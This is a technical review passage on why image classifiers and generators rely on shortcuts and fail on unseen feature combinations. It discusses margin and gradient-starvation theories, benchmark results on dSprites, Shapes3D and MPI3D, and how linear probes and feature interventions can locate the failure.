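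A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples scored 100% in training but below 40% on a test set where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the data. It scored about 90% on test examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% where it was wrong. Simplicity can't explain why the classifier favored the shortcut over the more reliable cue, since each is a single number in the input.

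Puli and colleagues trace the failure to how cross-entropy treats examples the model already classifies correctly. The loss keeps falling as the margins on these examples grow, so training keeps changing the weights. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, long training brings it towards the *max-margin* classifier, the one with the smallest total squared weight that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A cue multiplied by 10 needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same margin, so using it adds less to that total.

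A simplified calculation shows how this can favour a shortcut that is sometimes wrong. Let s be the intended cue's contribution to the margin and c the shortcut's. Examples that match the shortcut have a margin of s + c, and exceptions have a margin of s − c. The classifier can raise the exceptions to a margin of 1 by putting weight on the random noise in those particular examples, in effect memorising them. Suppose that there are k exceptions, that each one's noise has a squared length of 300, and that it has nothing in common with the noise in other examples. The total squared weight is then

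s² + c²/100 + k(1 − s + c)²/300.

Relying only on the intended cue (s = 1, c = 0) gives a penalty of 1. With ten exceptions, the smallest penalty that still gives the matching examples a margin of 1 is 0.125, at about s = 0.125 and c = 0.875. The classifier gets most of its margin from the shortcut and memorises the exceptions. In this version, 100 exceptions would be enough to make the classifier rely slightly more on the intended cue. The real classifier still relied more on the shortcut with about that many, but the calculation ignores chance overlaps between the noise in different examples.

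Without the noise, the classifier can't memorise anything, and a single exception forces it to give the shortcut no weight. In generated images, small random differences in position, shade or background could have the same effect as the noise.

Puli and colleagues' theorem requires that fewer than a tenth of the examples be exceptions, that the input have enough dimensions relative to the number of exceptions, and that the shortcut be sufficiently amplified. The theorem doesn't specify the constants in the last two conditions, so an experimenter can't check whether a given image set meets them. It doesn't require the model to have more weights than training examples, although researchers often blame shortcuts on models that do.

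Puli and colleagues also prove that if a linear classifier with fewer weights than examples has the same margin on every example, it must use only the intended cue. Any use of the shortcut would raise the margins of examples where the shortcut matches the label and lower those of the exceptions. They argue that this is why penalising large outputs works. They also show that their example violates an assumption of the starvation theory.

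### Where the explanations disagree

For a linear classifier on a fully correlated set, the starvation and margin arguments both imply that each cue's contribution to the margin is proportional to the square of its amplification. An experimenter therefore has to change the network, the loss or the data to tell the two explanations apart.

| Change | Kernel argument | Gradient starvation | Margin argument |
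|---|---|---|---|
| Use a linear network | No bias, by the theorem's measure | Bias can remain | Bias can remain |
| Use squared error instead of cross-entropy | Bias remains | The theorem doesn't apply | The theorem doesn't apply |
| Remove noise that helps to memorise exceptions | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Bias disappears in a linear classifier |

Hermann and colleagues used squared error in all their experiments and still found a bias, so cross-entropy can't be the only cause. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, tested this more directly by training small ReLU networks with cross-entropy and with squared error, each with and without a penalty on large outputs. The preference for the shortcut persisted in every case. On coloured digits whose colour matched the label 95% of the time in training, networks scored about 92% on a balanced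 test under every loss, compared with more than 98% for networks trained on ordinary digits.

They also show why the spread of examples within a class matters, which the kernel proof of Hermann and colleagues leaves out. Imagine that the images of each colour-shape combination form a cluster, with all the cluster centres at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin. For a linear network trained with squared error, the weight on the direction of cluster k has size

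π_k / (v + π_k),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the training images and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose a matching combination makes up 45% of the images and a mismatched one 5%. If v is 0.5, the weights are about 0.47 and 0.09, so the common combination has five times the influence. If v is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83, and the imbalance almost vanishes.

This seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose penalties on large outputs brought linear classifiers close to 100% accuracy, but the two studies used different kinds of data. In Puli and colleagues' example, the second number is exactly the label, so a weight of 1 on it gives zero squared error, and no other linear rule does as well. In the clusters that Lim and colleagues studied, every image deviates from its cluster's centre, so no linear rule can output exactly −1 or +1 for all of them, and the rule with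 the smallest error favours the common combinations. Whether the penalty helps may therefore depend on how precisely a network can extract the intended cue.

Linear models can be biased under squared error too. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) finds that their reliance on a shortcut depends on how the features vary together and on the strength of regularisation (the penalty on large weights). For uncorrelated features of unit variance, a penalty of strength r multiplies each feature's contribution by α²/(α² + r), where α is the feature's amplification. With r = 1, this halves the contribution of a feature with an amplification of 1 but barely changes that of a feature with an amplification of 64.

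*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) supports starvation without treating the network as linear in its weights, as earlier support did. It analyses a two-layer ReLU network trained with cross-entropy. The intended label depends on two inputs jointly, as location did for the stars and moons, so neither input is informative alone. When the shortcut is as strong as possible, it exponentially suppresses learning of the intended rule, and the network relies on the shortcut even with enough examples to learn that rule without the shortcut present.

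When the shortcut has exceptions, fading error signals can have the opposite effect. Images that match the shortcut soon contribute almost nothing, but the network still gets the exceptions wrong, so their signals stay strong. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, the shortcut was right on 90% of the training examples. In two-layer transformers, the exceptions eventually produced gradients about 17 to 27 times as large as those from the other examples, and the models learned the true rule. In one-layer transformers, the ratio was only about 9 to 11, and the models kept relying on the shortcut. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports something similar in networks trained on coloured digits at a high learning rate. Their reliance on colour repeatedly grew and was then reversed by large updates, which the paper tentatively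 attributes to misclassified exceptions.

However, a network that can memorise the exceptions may reduce these errors without learning the intended cue. In that case, starvation could explain why the network learns the shortcut early, and the margin argument could explain why it still relies on the shortcut after long training.

None of the three arguments explains every effect of the training setup. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained three-layer networks on data with simple shortcut features and complex intended ones. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) relied heavily on the shortcut, while Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, made more use of the intended features. The margin argument doesn't obviously predict this difference, since Puli and colleagues cite proofs that Adam also tends towards max-margin solutions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*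 reports that when both halves of a two-part image predict the label, the choice of activation function can make a network favour either half, so knowing that a network is nonlinear isn't enough to predict which cue it will use.

The effect of depth also needs an explanation. Hermann and colleagues found that bias grew with depth in their experiments, but their proof covers only two layers. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, however, the deeper models escaped the shortcut. The tasks and architectures differ too much to compare the results directly.

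An experimenter can test some of these explanations with four training runs on generated shapes, using the same network and a set where colour predicts the correct label 95% of the time and shape always does. Two runs use cross-entropy and two use squared error, with random pixel noise added to the images in one run of each pair. The runs need to be compared at equal training accuracy, because the network learns at different speeds under the two losses. If the network relies on colour just as strongly under squared error, the max-margin effect of cross-entropy is unlikely to be the main cause. If it relies on colour much less without the noise, the network trained with noise was probably memorising the images where colour is wrong.

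## Failure on unseen combinations when every feature value was seen

In a fully correlated set, a network can get every label right from colour alone. It can't do so on the six-cell grid from the checklist, which withholds red triangles, blue squares and green circles. A network that labels every training shape in that grid correctly must also be using the outline, but it may still call a red triangle a square.

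A network can fail on unseen combinations because the training labels exclude any rule that uses colour alone, but not a rule that mixes colour with shape. Suppose the network separates red squares from red circles by checking for corners. This always works in training, which includes no red triangles. But a red triangle also has corners, so the network labels it a square. In total, 729 pairs of rules fit the training labels perfectly, because shape and colour have separate outputs and each can label the three withheld combinations in 27 ways.

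A mixed rule is a shortcut as defined earlier, since it passes the in-distribution test and fails the recombined one. It isn't a shortcut in the narrower sense of using one cue in place of another. A few red circles would be enough to show that a network relied on colour alone, and this training set already contains many.

### Seventeen approaches on four sets of images

Schott and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, training more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches. Ten approaches trained architectures from random weights on labelled factors, three used networks pretrained on photographs, and four learned features with little or no labelling. The image sets were dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D and CelebGlow, which contains 216,000 artificial faces that vary in smile, age and blondness. About 30% of each set was used for training.

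The table shows the scores of a ResNet-50 trained from random weights and the best composition score of any approach. As before, a score of 0% is no better than guessing the average.

| Image set | Random split | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Best composition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, rotations below 90° | 100.0 | 81.0 | 98.7 | 68.6 | 99.1 |
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 62.8 | 100.0 |
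| CelebGlow | 99.3 | 79.5 | 89.3 | 48.6 | 83.9 |
| MPI3D | 100.0 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 22.0 | 49.0 |

Schott and colleagues conclude that all the models struggled, which is fair for the four datasets taken together but too strong for some of them. On dSprites without the ambiguous rotations, two architectures nearly solved the composition split. CoordConv, which receives each pixel's coordinates as extra input, scored 99.1%, and DenseNet, in which later layers can reuse the output of earlier ones, scored 97.6%. A plain convolutional network scored 53.3%. CoordConv's advantage makes sense because position is one of the recombined factors, but it didn't carry over to MPI3D, where CoordConv scored 27.7%.

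On Shapes3D, most approaches passed the composition and interpolation splits and failed only at extrapolation. Schott and colleagues suggest this is because the floor, wall and object stay in roughly the same places, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. In MPI3D, it must find the robot's finger before it can identify the colour of the tip. They add that most Shapes3D factors are colours, and changing a colour changes the values of the same pixels, whereas moving an object changes which pixels it occupies. They didn't test this explanation, for instance by moving the Shapes3D object around the room.

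The splits offer some support. All three standard sets have the easiest kind of composition split by Camposampiero and colleagues' index c, because changing a single value turns any test image into a training image. In Shapes3D, that change could be a new floor colour, which doesn't affect the object, whereas in MPI3D it means returning a robot joint to one of its first six positions, which can move the object to another part of the picture.

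The MPI3D split also withholds only combinations of joint positions. Every object colour still occurs with every object shape in training, although only at some arm positions. The fall from 100% to 26.3% is therefore poor evidence that networks can't combine colour with shape. It may instead occur because the test images show the arm in places where no training image did. Real photographs don't explain the fall, because ResNet-50 scored a similar 23.4% on crude computer renderings of the same scenes.

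### What stays accurate and what drifts

In another experiment, Schott and colleagues put one factor at a time outside its training values and scored each factor separately. For example, a network trained on small hearts might be tested on a larger heart at a familiar position. The size predictions were usually poor, while the position scores stayed close to those on the random split but varied more between models. Most of the error therefore came from the unfamiliar factor. Camera height in MPI3D was an exception, because changing it shifts everything else in the picture, and it had a large effect on the overall score.

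When a factor was beyond its training range, predictions fell back towards the middle. Schott and colleagues measured this with the ratio

r = |prediction − mean| / |true value − mean|,

where the mean is the factor's average in the training data. Take a horizontal position that ran from 0 to 24 in training, with a mean of 12. If the true position is 30 and the network answers 21, r is 9/18, or 0.5. Few of the ratios they measured reached 1. The architectures also made similar mistakes. On the three standard image sets, the out-of-range predictions of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.57.

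They interpret ratios below 1 as predictions inside the range seen in training, but the ratio can't establish that. In the example, an answer of 28 is outside the training range but still gives 0.89. An answer of 24, the nearest trained value, gives 0.67, but a network could produce that ratio either by stopping at the edge of its range or by shrinking its answers towards the mean. An answer of 3 gives 0.5, the same as 21, even though it is on the wrong side of the mean. Plotting predictions against true values would distinguish these cases.

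This drift is characteristic of tests with new feature values, so an experimenter who finds it in a recombined test should first check that every test value appeared in training.

### Whether disentangled features help

Features are *disentangled* when each internal number tracks one factor and ignores the rest. If one number gave an object's size whatever its shape, a network should be able to read that size even if training had shown the size and shape only separately. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with models that compress an image into a few numbers and redraw it from them. According to Schott and colleagues, the paper covered interpolation, extrapolation and a weak form of composition on dSprites and Shapes3D, and found limited generalisation. Uselis and colleagues cite it and a follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space*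 (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), among the work showing that disentangled features don't guarantee success on new combinations.

A model that redraws images could fail on a new combination because it infers the factors wrongly or because it can't draw the combination. To test only the first possibility, Schott and colleagues trained four methods that aim for disentangled features, froze the features, and trained a small network to predict the factors from them. On the composition split of dSprites without ambiguous rotations, the four methods scored between 4.3% and 58.9%, and the plain convolutional network scored 53.3%. On MPI3D, the best of the four scored 10.7% and the convolutional network 34.7%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the convolutional network learned its features from factor labels and the others didn't.

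More disentangled features tended to go with higher scores (a correlation of 0.63), but the strength of the relationship varied between image sets and splits. The small network scored above 99% on every split when Schott and colleagues gave it the true factor values instead of learned features, so perfectly disentangled features would have been enough. But a method can disentangle the factors in its training images and fail to do so in new combinations. The mathematical guarantees behind some of these methods apply only to images from the training distribution.

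### More partners and more values

Schott and colleagues fixed how much they withheld in their splits, while Uselis and colleagues varied it, using their grid of n values with k partners each. At n = 3 and k = 2, the ResNet-50s they trained were close to 100% accurate on the six training combinations, but accuracy fell by between 27% and 95% on the three withheld ones. That range must describe the worse factor in each image set, since accuracy on the better one fell by no more than 17%.

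The larger drops leave accuracy well below the 33% expected from guessing among three shapes. A drop of 95%, for example, leaves about 5%. A network could score that low by using colour to rule out the shape never paired with that colour in training, and reading enough of the shape to choose between the other two. If no red object in training is a triangle, ruling out triangles for red objects is a sound inference from the data. The table gives the expected shape score on withheld combinations for three kinds of behaviour.

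| Behaviour on withheld combinations | n = 3, k = 2 | n = 4, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads shape and ignores colour | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses among all shapes | 33% | 25% |
| Considers only the usual partners of the colour | 0% | 0% |

So the failures at k = 2 probably involve shortcuts, even though colour alone can't determine the training labels. The earlier check for errors that favour the colour's usual partners would help confirm this.

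Models did better on unseen combinations when each feature value appeared in more combinations during training. Uselis and colleagues trained models on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in ten colours. They report that a ResNet-50 scored 66.0% on unseen combinations when each of the ten digits appeared in four colours, and 95.1% when each appeared in eight. A vision transformer improved from 71.0% to 94.5%. The number of images stayed the same, so the gain must come from the new pairings.

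Accuracy on unseen combinations also rose when Uselis and colleagues increased the number of values per factor, n, while withholding one partner per value (k = n − 1) and keeping the number of images fixed. They attribute this to the greater variety of labels, but the correlation between the factors also weakens as n grows. The information colour provides about shape falls from 0.58 bits at n = 3 to 0.15 bits at n = 10. Colour is therefore less useful for predicting shape, which could produce the same improvement.

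Accuracy also rose with n when k stayed fixed, which is harder to explain that way because coverage then falls and colour becomes more informative about shape. A correct guess also becomes less likely as n rises, so chance doesn't explain the improvement. Variety in the values themselves seems to matter, but these experiments don't show why.

### Whether more images of the same kind help

Uselis and colleagues also claim that training on more images of the same combinations does little to improve accuracy on unseen ones. They trained ResNet-50s at n = 3 on 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 images of Shapes3D and of coloured digits, and on up to 120,000 images for two sets of flat shapes. Accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60% to 80% below accuracy on seen ones. The 27% to 95% drops come from a separate experiment, but the paper's summary of the section gives only the 60% to 80% figure, as if it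 covered both.

The data-size experiment can't support the claim because it used k = 1, which makes the two factors fully correlated. Adding more images then can't distinguish between the rules that fit them. The experiment confirms that more images don't overcome a complete correlation, but it can't show whether they would help if something favored learning the factors separately.

A proper test needs at least two partners per value. Uselis and colleagues report one in their appendix, using MPI3D photographs at n = 3 and k = 2, and there too accuracy on unseen combinations didn't improve with more images. But that test covers only one image set and one grid. Weaker evidence comes from a vision transformer trained on flat shapes with 13 of 14 partners per value, which scored 66.0% with 60,000 images and 57.3% with 120,000. The extra images are unlikely to have lowered accuracy, so the gap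 of nearly nine points suggests how much such scores can vary between runs.

In theory, too, extra images should help little. Marty and colleagues' account of message length implies that if two rules fit all the labels equally well, more images of the same kind can't favour the more complex one. At k = 2, a separate rule for each colour and a single rule for all colours both fit perfectly. But this argument assumes that the network has already learned one of these rules, and a network trained on too few images may not have learned to recognise the shapes at all. Studies with other designs help to show how many images that takes.

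### Features organised by object

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) reduced the variety of training combinations while keeping the number of images at 40,000. Each image showed several objects, and a transformer answered questions about them. In CLEVRTex, one of their three image worlds, each object has a shape, a size and a material, giving 192 possible combinations. They reserved 20% of these for the test on unseen combinations and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of the total.

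The transformer received each image in one of two forms. In the first, DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on photographs, supplies 256 vectors, each tied mainly to one patch of the image. The second, *object-centric* form compresses these into seven vectors, called slots, which compete to account for different parts of the scene, so each slot tends to describe one object. The table gives the percentage of questions about unseen CLEVRTex objects that the transformer answered correctly with each form.

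| Share of possible objects in training | Patches, 2-layer transformer | Slots, 2-layer transformer | Patches, 5-layer transformer | Slots, 5-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots helped most when the transformer was small. With the larger one, patches did better at 80%, and slots and patches did equally well at 20%. The pattern was similar in the other two worlds, but the differences were smaller. Having fewer vectors doesn't alone explain the advantage of slots. When Kapl and colleagues cut the patches to seven vectors by other means, the small transformer's accuracy at 40% fell by 4.8 or 9.1 points, whereas slots raised it by 12.3.

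Neither version prevented the large fall in accuracy as training variety decreased, and better vision might not have prevented it either. Kapl and colleagues also gave the transformer a list of each object's true properties, so it didn't have to identify them from an image. It correctly answered nearly every question about new CLEVRTex objects after training on 80% of the possible objects, but struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on 20%. A network can learn rules tied to particular pairings of values even when every value is correctly identified. If all the large cubes in training were metal, for example, it could answer "metal" from the size and shape without using the material.

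Accuracy on the ordinary test moved the other way. It rose as variety fell, because there were fewer kinds of object to learn.

These experiments also compared the effects of object variety and the number of images. Nearly every model trained on about 16,000 images with 80% of the objects did at least as well on new objects as the same model trained on all 40,000 images with 40% of the objects. But in MOVi-C, another of the three worlds, models trained on up to about 8,000 images did little better than a network given only the questions, and greater variety made little difference. With more images, doubling the number helped more when variety was high. The claim that extra images don't help therefore holds best once a network has enough images to learn the basic task.

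### Image generators trained on shapes

An image generator works in the opposite direction, drawing a picture from the factor values it receives. Sethi and colleagues trained diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, and measured the results with simple programs that estimate the size, colour or shape of what appears in each image.

One experiment used four shapes and eight colours, with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 training images in total. For a given total, raising the coverage, meaning the share of shape-colour pairings included in training, improved accuracy on unseen pairings, even though it left fewer images for each trained pairing. Adding images at the same coverage did not consistently improve accuracy. At 75% coverage, the highest tested, the models trained on 10,000 images drew every withheld pairing correctly.

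They then varied the number of shapes (four or eight) and colours (eight or sixteen), with about 15,000 images each time. Accuracy on unseen combinations was near 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. When training covers 25% of the combinations, each shape has an average of two partner colours if there are eight colours and four if there are sixteen, so the same coverage can give quite different results. A study should report the average number of partners per feature value as well as the percentage of combinations covered.

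Rounding can also make the percentage misleading. In a separate experiment, a colour-and-shape set labelled 25% contained 11 of the 32 combinations, or 34%. Models trained on its roughly 3,400 images got 93.2% of shapes and 94.5% of colours right on unseen pairings. The models with two partners per shape had more than four times as many images but got both features right only about 40% of the time. Other details of the two experiments may have differed, but a shortage of images can't explain the lower score.

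In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) extended the question to scenes with several objects. They used ten-by-ten grids that paired a sphere's colour with a cube's colour, a colour with a number of spheres, or a colour with the angle between two spheres. They withheld 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 diagonals, leaving each value with 10, 9, 7, 5 or 2 partners, and kept the total number of images comparable. As they withheld more diagonals, the models' ability to generate unseen combinations collapsed. Pairs of object colours were the easiest to recombine, followed by colour with number, then colour with angle. Models trained on the full grid serve as the reference networks here.

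Jeong and colleagues note that some earlier controlled studies reported success at recombination. Those studies mostly used single objects and continuous inputs, such as exact amounts of red, green and blue, so their results may not apply to separate categories or crowded scenes.

### What a generator's errors add

A classifier that labels a small red triangle "square" outputs only that label, whereas a generator given the same description outputs an image in which the experimenter can measure every factor, including those the description left unspecified. The table shows accuracy on unseen pairings in Sethi and colleagues' experiments, averaged over six seeds.

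| Factors paired | Factor scored | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 |
| Size and shape | Shape | 34.4 | 82.5 | 93.7 |
| Position and shape | Position | 97.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Shape and count | Count | 69.6 | 83.7 | 46.4 |

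At 50% coverage in the first pair, 82.5% of the images had the right shape but only 50.5% had the right size. So in at least 32% of the images, the generator produced the right shape at the wrong size, rather than copying a whole training image or producing something unrecognisable. An experimenter can also measure how far off the size is, and whether it matches a size that the shape had in training.

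The two scores aren't equally strict, though. A shape counts as right if it falls in the correct category out of four, while the basic size test requires the drawn and requested areas to overlap by at least 90% of their combined area. A circle with a requested radius of 10 pixels fails if its radius is about half a pixel too small. If the test for paired factors is similar, some of the "wrong" sizes may be very close. Reporting the average error in pixels alongside the accuracy would show whether they are.

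Shape and count is the only pair in which neither factor improved with coverage. Labelling the pair on that basis would have been misleading, because the objects touched in most of the images and the scoring program treated several as one. The generator could therefore have drawn the right number of objects, or the right shapes, and still scored low.

Generators can also show whether an error in one factor affects the others. When Sethi and colleagues requested a position outside the training range, size accuracy fell from near 100% to 8.9% in the models trained on position and size, although the requested sizes were familiar. In a model trained on four factors, the same test reduced shape accuracy from 100% to 32%, while colour stayed at 100%. Requesting an unfamiliar size did not affect position. Schott and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in models that take images as input.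 Most familiar factors stay accurate when another is out of range, and the clearest exceptions involve position.

But a generator's failure isn't direct evidence about a classifier. The generator receives "red" and "triangle" as separate inputs, so it can't confuse them before turning them into pixels, whereas a classifier has to find both in the same pixels. An experimenter could train a generator and a classifier on the same six cells and test both on the other three. If the generator draws red triangles correctly and the classifier labels them squares, the six cells are varied enough for at least one kind of network to recombine colour and shape, and the classifier's failure must be partly due to its task or its training.

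## Finding out whether the features or the final classifier failed

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers, its *features*, and the last layer scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of those numbers. If a network classifies a red triangle as a square, its features may represent the triangle badly, or the last layer may weight good features wrongly.

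Linear probes help to tell these apart:

1. Freeze the trained network and record its features for images of every combination.
2. Train one linear probe per factor, for example one for colour and one for shape.
3. Test the probes on new images of the combinations that the network never saw.
4. Compare the probes with the network's own answers, image by image.

The result depends heavily on which combinations the probe trains on in step 2.

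### Two probes that can disagree

Suppose a network has only two features. It places blue circles at (1, 1), red circles at (4, 2) and blue squares at (0, 4), and it has never seen a red square. Changing blue to red adds (3, 1), and changing a circle to a square adds (−1, 3). If these changes are the same for every image, we can work out where red squares belong:

red circle + blue square − blue circle = (4, 2) + (0, 4) − (1, 1) = (3, 5).

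Features like these are *linearly factored*, which means that the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector per factor value:

h(colour, shape) = u(colour) + v(shape).

A shape probe trained on the three seen combinations calculates −x + 3y, because (−1, 3) is the direction that separates squares from circles by the widest gap. Both kinds of circle score 2 and blue squares score 12, so the threshold is halfway between, at 7. Red squares, the unseen combination, are at (3, 5) and also score 12, so the probe classifies them correctly.

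But the network might put red squares at (5, 2) instead. They would then score 1, and the same probe would classify them as circles. A probe trained on all four combinations could still separate the shapes by calculating x + 3y, which gives 4 and 10 for the circles and 12 and 11 for the squares. That probe would score 100% for either network, so its score shows only that the features contain information about shape. The probe trained on the seen combinations tests whether a way of reading shape carries over to a new combination.

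| Network on withheld combinations | Probe trained on seen combinations | Probe trained on all combinations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The last layer misreads usable features |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The information is there, but this way of reading it doesn't carry over |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The information is missing, or a linear probe can't read it |

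If the network has one output per factor, its last layer is already a linear classifier trained on the seen combinations. A linear probe trained on the same features and combinations will usually make the same mistakes. The result in the first row is therefore most likely when the network has one output per combination or when the probe reads an earlier layer.

A probe trained on the seen combinations can also fail when the features contain the information it needs. If no red object in its training set is a triangle, the probe can learn to rule out triangles for red objects, just as the network can. In one experiment, Uselis and colleagues trained probes on the frozen features of a ResNet-50 that had learned from photographs without labels. As the probes' training set grew from 25% to 93% of the combinations, a linear probe's accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 60% to 80%. Because the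 features stayed the same, missing information can't explain the low score at 25%. With the largest training set, a probe with two hidden layers reached 92%, so some of the information was present in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) warn in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that a probe with enough capacity could make almost any features look well organised by memorising them. With 64 features and only nine colour-shape combinations, even a linear probe trained on all nine may be able to give each one an arbitrary label.

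An experimenter can check for this by training the probe on a meaningless grouping. The colours and shapes are each numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the label is the remainder when colour plus shape is divided by 3. No linear probe can read this label from perfectly factored features. If the probe learns it as easily as it learns shape, the features keep the nine combinations apart, and the high score for shape isn't evidence that the network represents shape separately from colour. Probing an untrained copy of the network also helps, since Hermann and Lampinen's probes could read colour perfectly from one.

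### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe has its own weights, so it can succeed with information that the network does not use. In the two-feature example, suppose the network trained only on blue circles and red squares, and its last layer calculates 3x + y. With red squares at (3, 5), both kinds of red object score 14 and both kinds of blue object score 4. The network therefore classifies by colour and labels every red circle a square, while a probe could read shape perfectly from the same features.

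To find out whether the network uses the information, we have to change the features and see whether its answer changes. Adding (−1, 3) to a red circle's features turns them into those of a red square. The last layer's score changes by 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so that layer doesn't use the shape direction. This arithmetic is enough for a linear last layer, but for an earlier layer we have to edit the features there and run the rest of the network.

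Such an intervention is more convincing if a random change of the same length has much less effect on the shape answer, and if the intervention itself doesn't alter the colour answer. Even then, the edited features may be unlike those of any real image, and the network's response to them may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour. Replacing part of one image's features with the same part from another image reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

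An intervention can also help to locate the fault directly. Take the six-cell grid from the checklist, where red triangles are among the withheld combinations. From the average features of three trained combinations, calculate where a red triangle would be if the features were linearly factored:

red circle + blue triangle − blue circle.

The next step is to pass the calculated vector to the network's last layer. If the network misclassifies images of red triangles but classifies the calculated vector as a triangle, the earlier layers have mapped red triangles to the wrong place in feature space. If it misclassifies the calculated vector too, the last layer would fail even with factored features.

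### Why a score of zero was to be expected

*Complexity Induction*, a single-author preprint by Aleksandr Abramov, gives a clear example of a last layer that couldn't have succeeded. Its network ends in 64 features and a linear layer with twelve outputs, one for each combination of four colours and three shapes. After ordinary training, the network scored over 99% on the ten classes it had seen and, in every run, 0% on the two withheld classes. The withheld classes were red circles and yellow triangles in the first version, and green circles and blue triangles in the second.

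The zero comes from the design fault described earlier, giving the network one output per combination. The labels were *one-hot*, meaning that the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the score of class i is

q_i − y_i,

where q_i is the probability that the network gives to class i and y_i is the target. For "red circle", y_i is 0 on every training image, so the slope is always positive and every training step pushes the score down, whatever the features contain.

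Abramov then froze the trained features and fitted a new last layer with *soft labels*, which spread the target over several classes. Each class's share depends on how many letters its name has in common with the correct name. "Red-circle" and "red-triangle" have the three letters of "red" in common, and the three different words in the two names have 17 letters in total, so their similarity is 3/17, or 0.18. The correct class starts at 1, each other class starts at its similarity to the correct class, and the values are then scaled to add up to 1. For an image of a red triangle, the targets are as follows.

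| Class | Share of the target |
|---|---|
| Red triangle | 35% |
| Blue triangle | 19% |
| Green triangle | 18% |
| Yellow triangle (withheld) | 17% |
| Red circle (withheld) | 6% |
| Red rectangle | 5% |
| The other six classes | 0% |

With the new last layer, average accuracy on the withheld classes rose to 0.773 in the first version and 0.412 in the second.

| Withheld class | Ordinary labels | Soft labels, last layer only | Soft labels, whole network |
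|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0% | 70.7% | 70.8% |
| Yellow triangle | 0% | 83.8% | 56.7% |
| Green circle | 0% | 74.3% | 41.9% |
| Blue triangle | 0% | 10.4% | 0.2% |

The printed scores for green circles and blue triangles average 0.424, not 0.412. Training the whole network with soft labels did no better than replacing the last layer. Abramov concludes that ordinary training had already partly separated colour from shape, and that the soft labels made the last layer use that separation.

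However, the soft labels also supply a lot of information. They give the output for "red circle" a positive target on every red object and every circle in training, and a target of zero on everything else. The last layer therefore learns to associate that output with red and with circles, even though it never sees a red circle. The preprint presents its classes as if the network were given no information about their internal structure, but the similarity formula splits each name at the hyphen and compares the colours and shapes separately. The labels also depend on spelling, since renaming red to "crimson" would give the red-circle class a larger share of the target for red triangles.

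The features must still have contributed, because the "red circle" output can score highest only if the features of a real red circle resemble those of both other red objects and other circles. How much of that resemblance came from training is unclear without the same test on an untrained network. Another useful control would shuffle the names, so that the output for "red circle" was tied to blue objects and triangles. A simpler test would fit separate colour and shape probes to the ten seen classes, since these don't need an output for "red circle".

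Abramov then changed the features themselves by adding copies of training images with false labels that shared a colour or shape with the true one, such as a red circle labelled "red triangle". No false label named a withheld class. When Abramov froze these features and fitted the last layer with soft labels, the averages rose to 0.911 and 0.614. With the same number of false labels chosen at random, they were 0.613 and 0.434. This gap suggests that the shared words improved the features. The comparison with random labels is fairer than the one with the original network, which trained for 50 epochs while these networks trained for 200. All of these results come from one small architecture and two choices of withheld classes, and blue triangles remained hard throughout.

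### How factored features become with more combinations

Uselis and colleagues measured how closely the features of networks trained from scratch match the sum of one vector per factor value. Their measure is

R² = 1 − (squared distance from features to sums) / (squared distance from features to their average),

with both distances added up over all images. A value of 1 means that the sums reproduce the features exactly. They also measured the angles between the vectors of different factors, where a cosine of 0 means a right angle. They calculated both on images of every combination, and trained a linear probe on every combination as well.

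They describe three phases as coverage grows. With few combinations, the features are "spurious", the probe scores below 80%, and the network does no better than chance on unseen combinations. With moderate coverage, the probe reaches 100%, but the network scores only 60% to 80% on unseen combinations. With high coverage, R² exceeds 0.8, the vectors for different factors are nearly at right angles to each other, and the network scores above 90% on most of the image sets.

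The paper's main text and summary give different boundaries for the phases. The main text puts the second phase at 25% to 75% of combinations and omits the range from 10% to 25%, while the summary starts the phase at 10%. In the last phase, the average cosine is below 0.1 in the main text and below 0.2 in the summary. The thresholds are therefore better treated as rough descriptions than as coverage targets.

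"Spurious" is also too strong a name for the first phase. A probe that scores 70% on ten digits does far better than the 10% expected from guessing, so the features must still contain much of the information about the digit. With ten values per factor, 10% coverage pairs each value with only one value of the other factor. The two factors are then fully correlated, so the network may have used the other cue instead.

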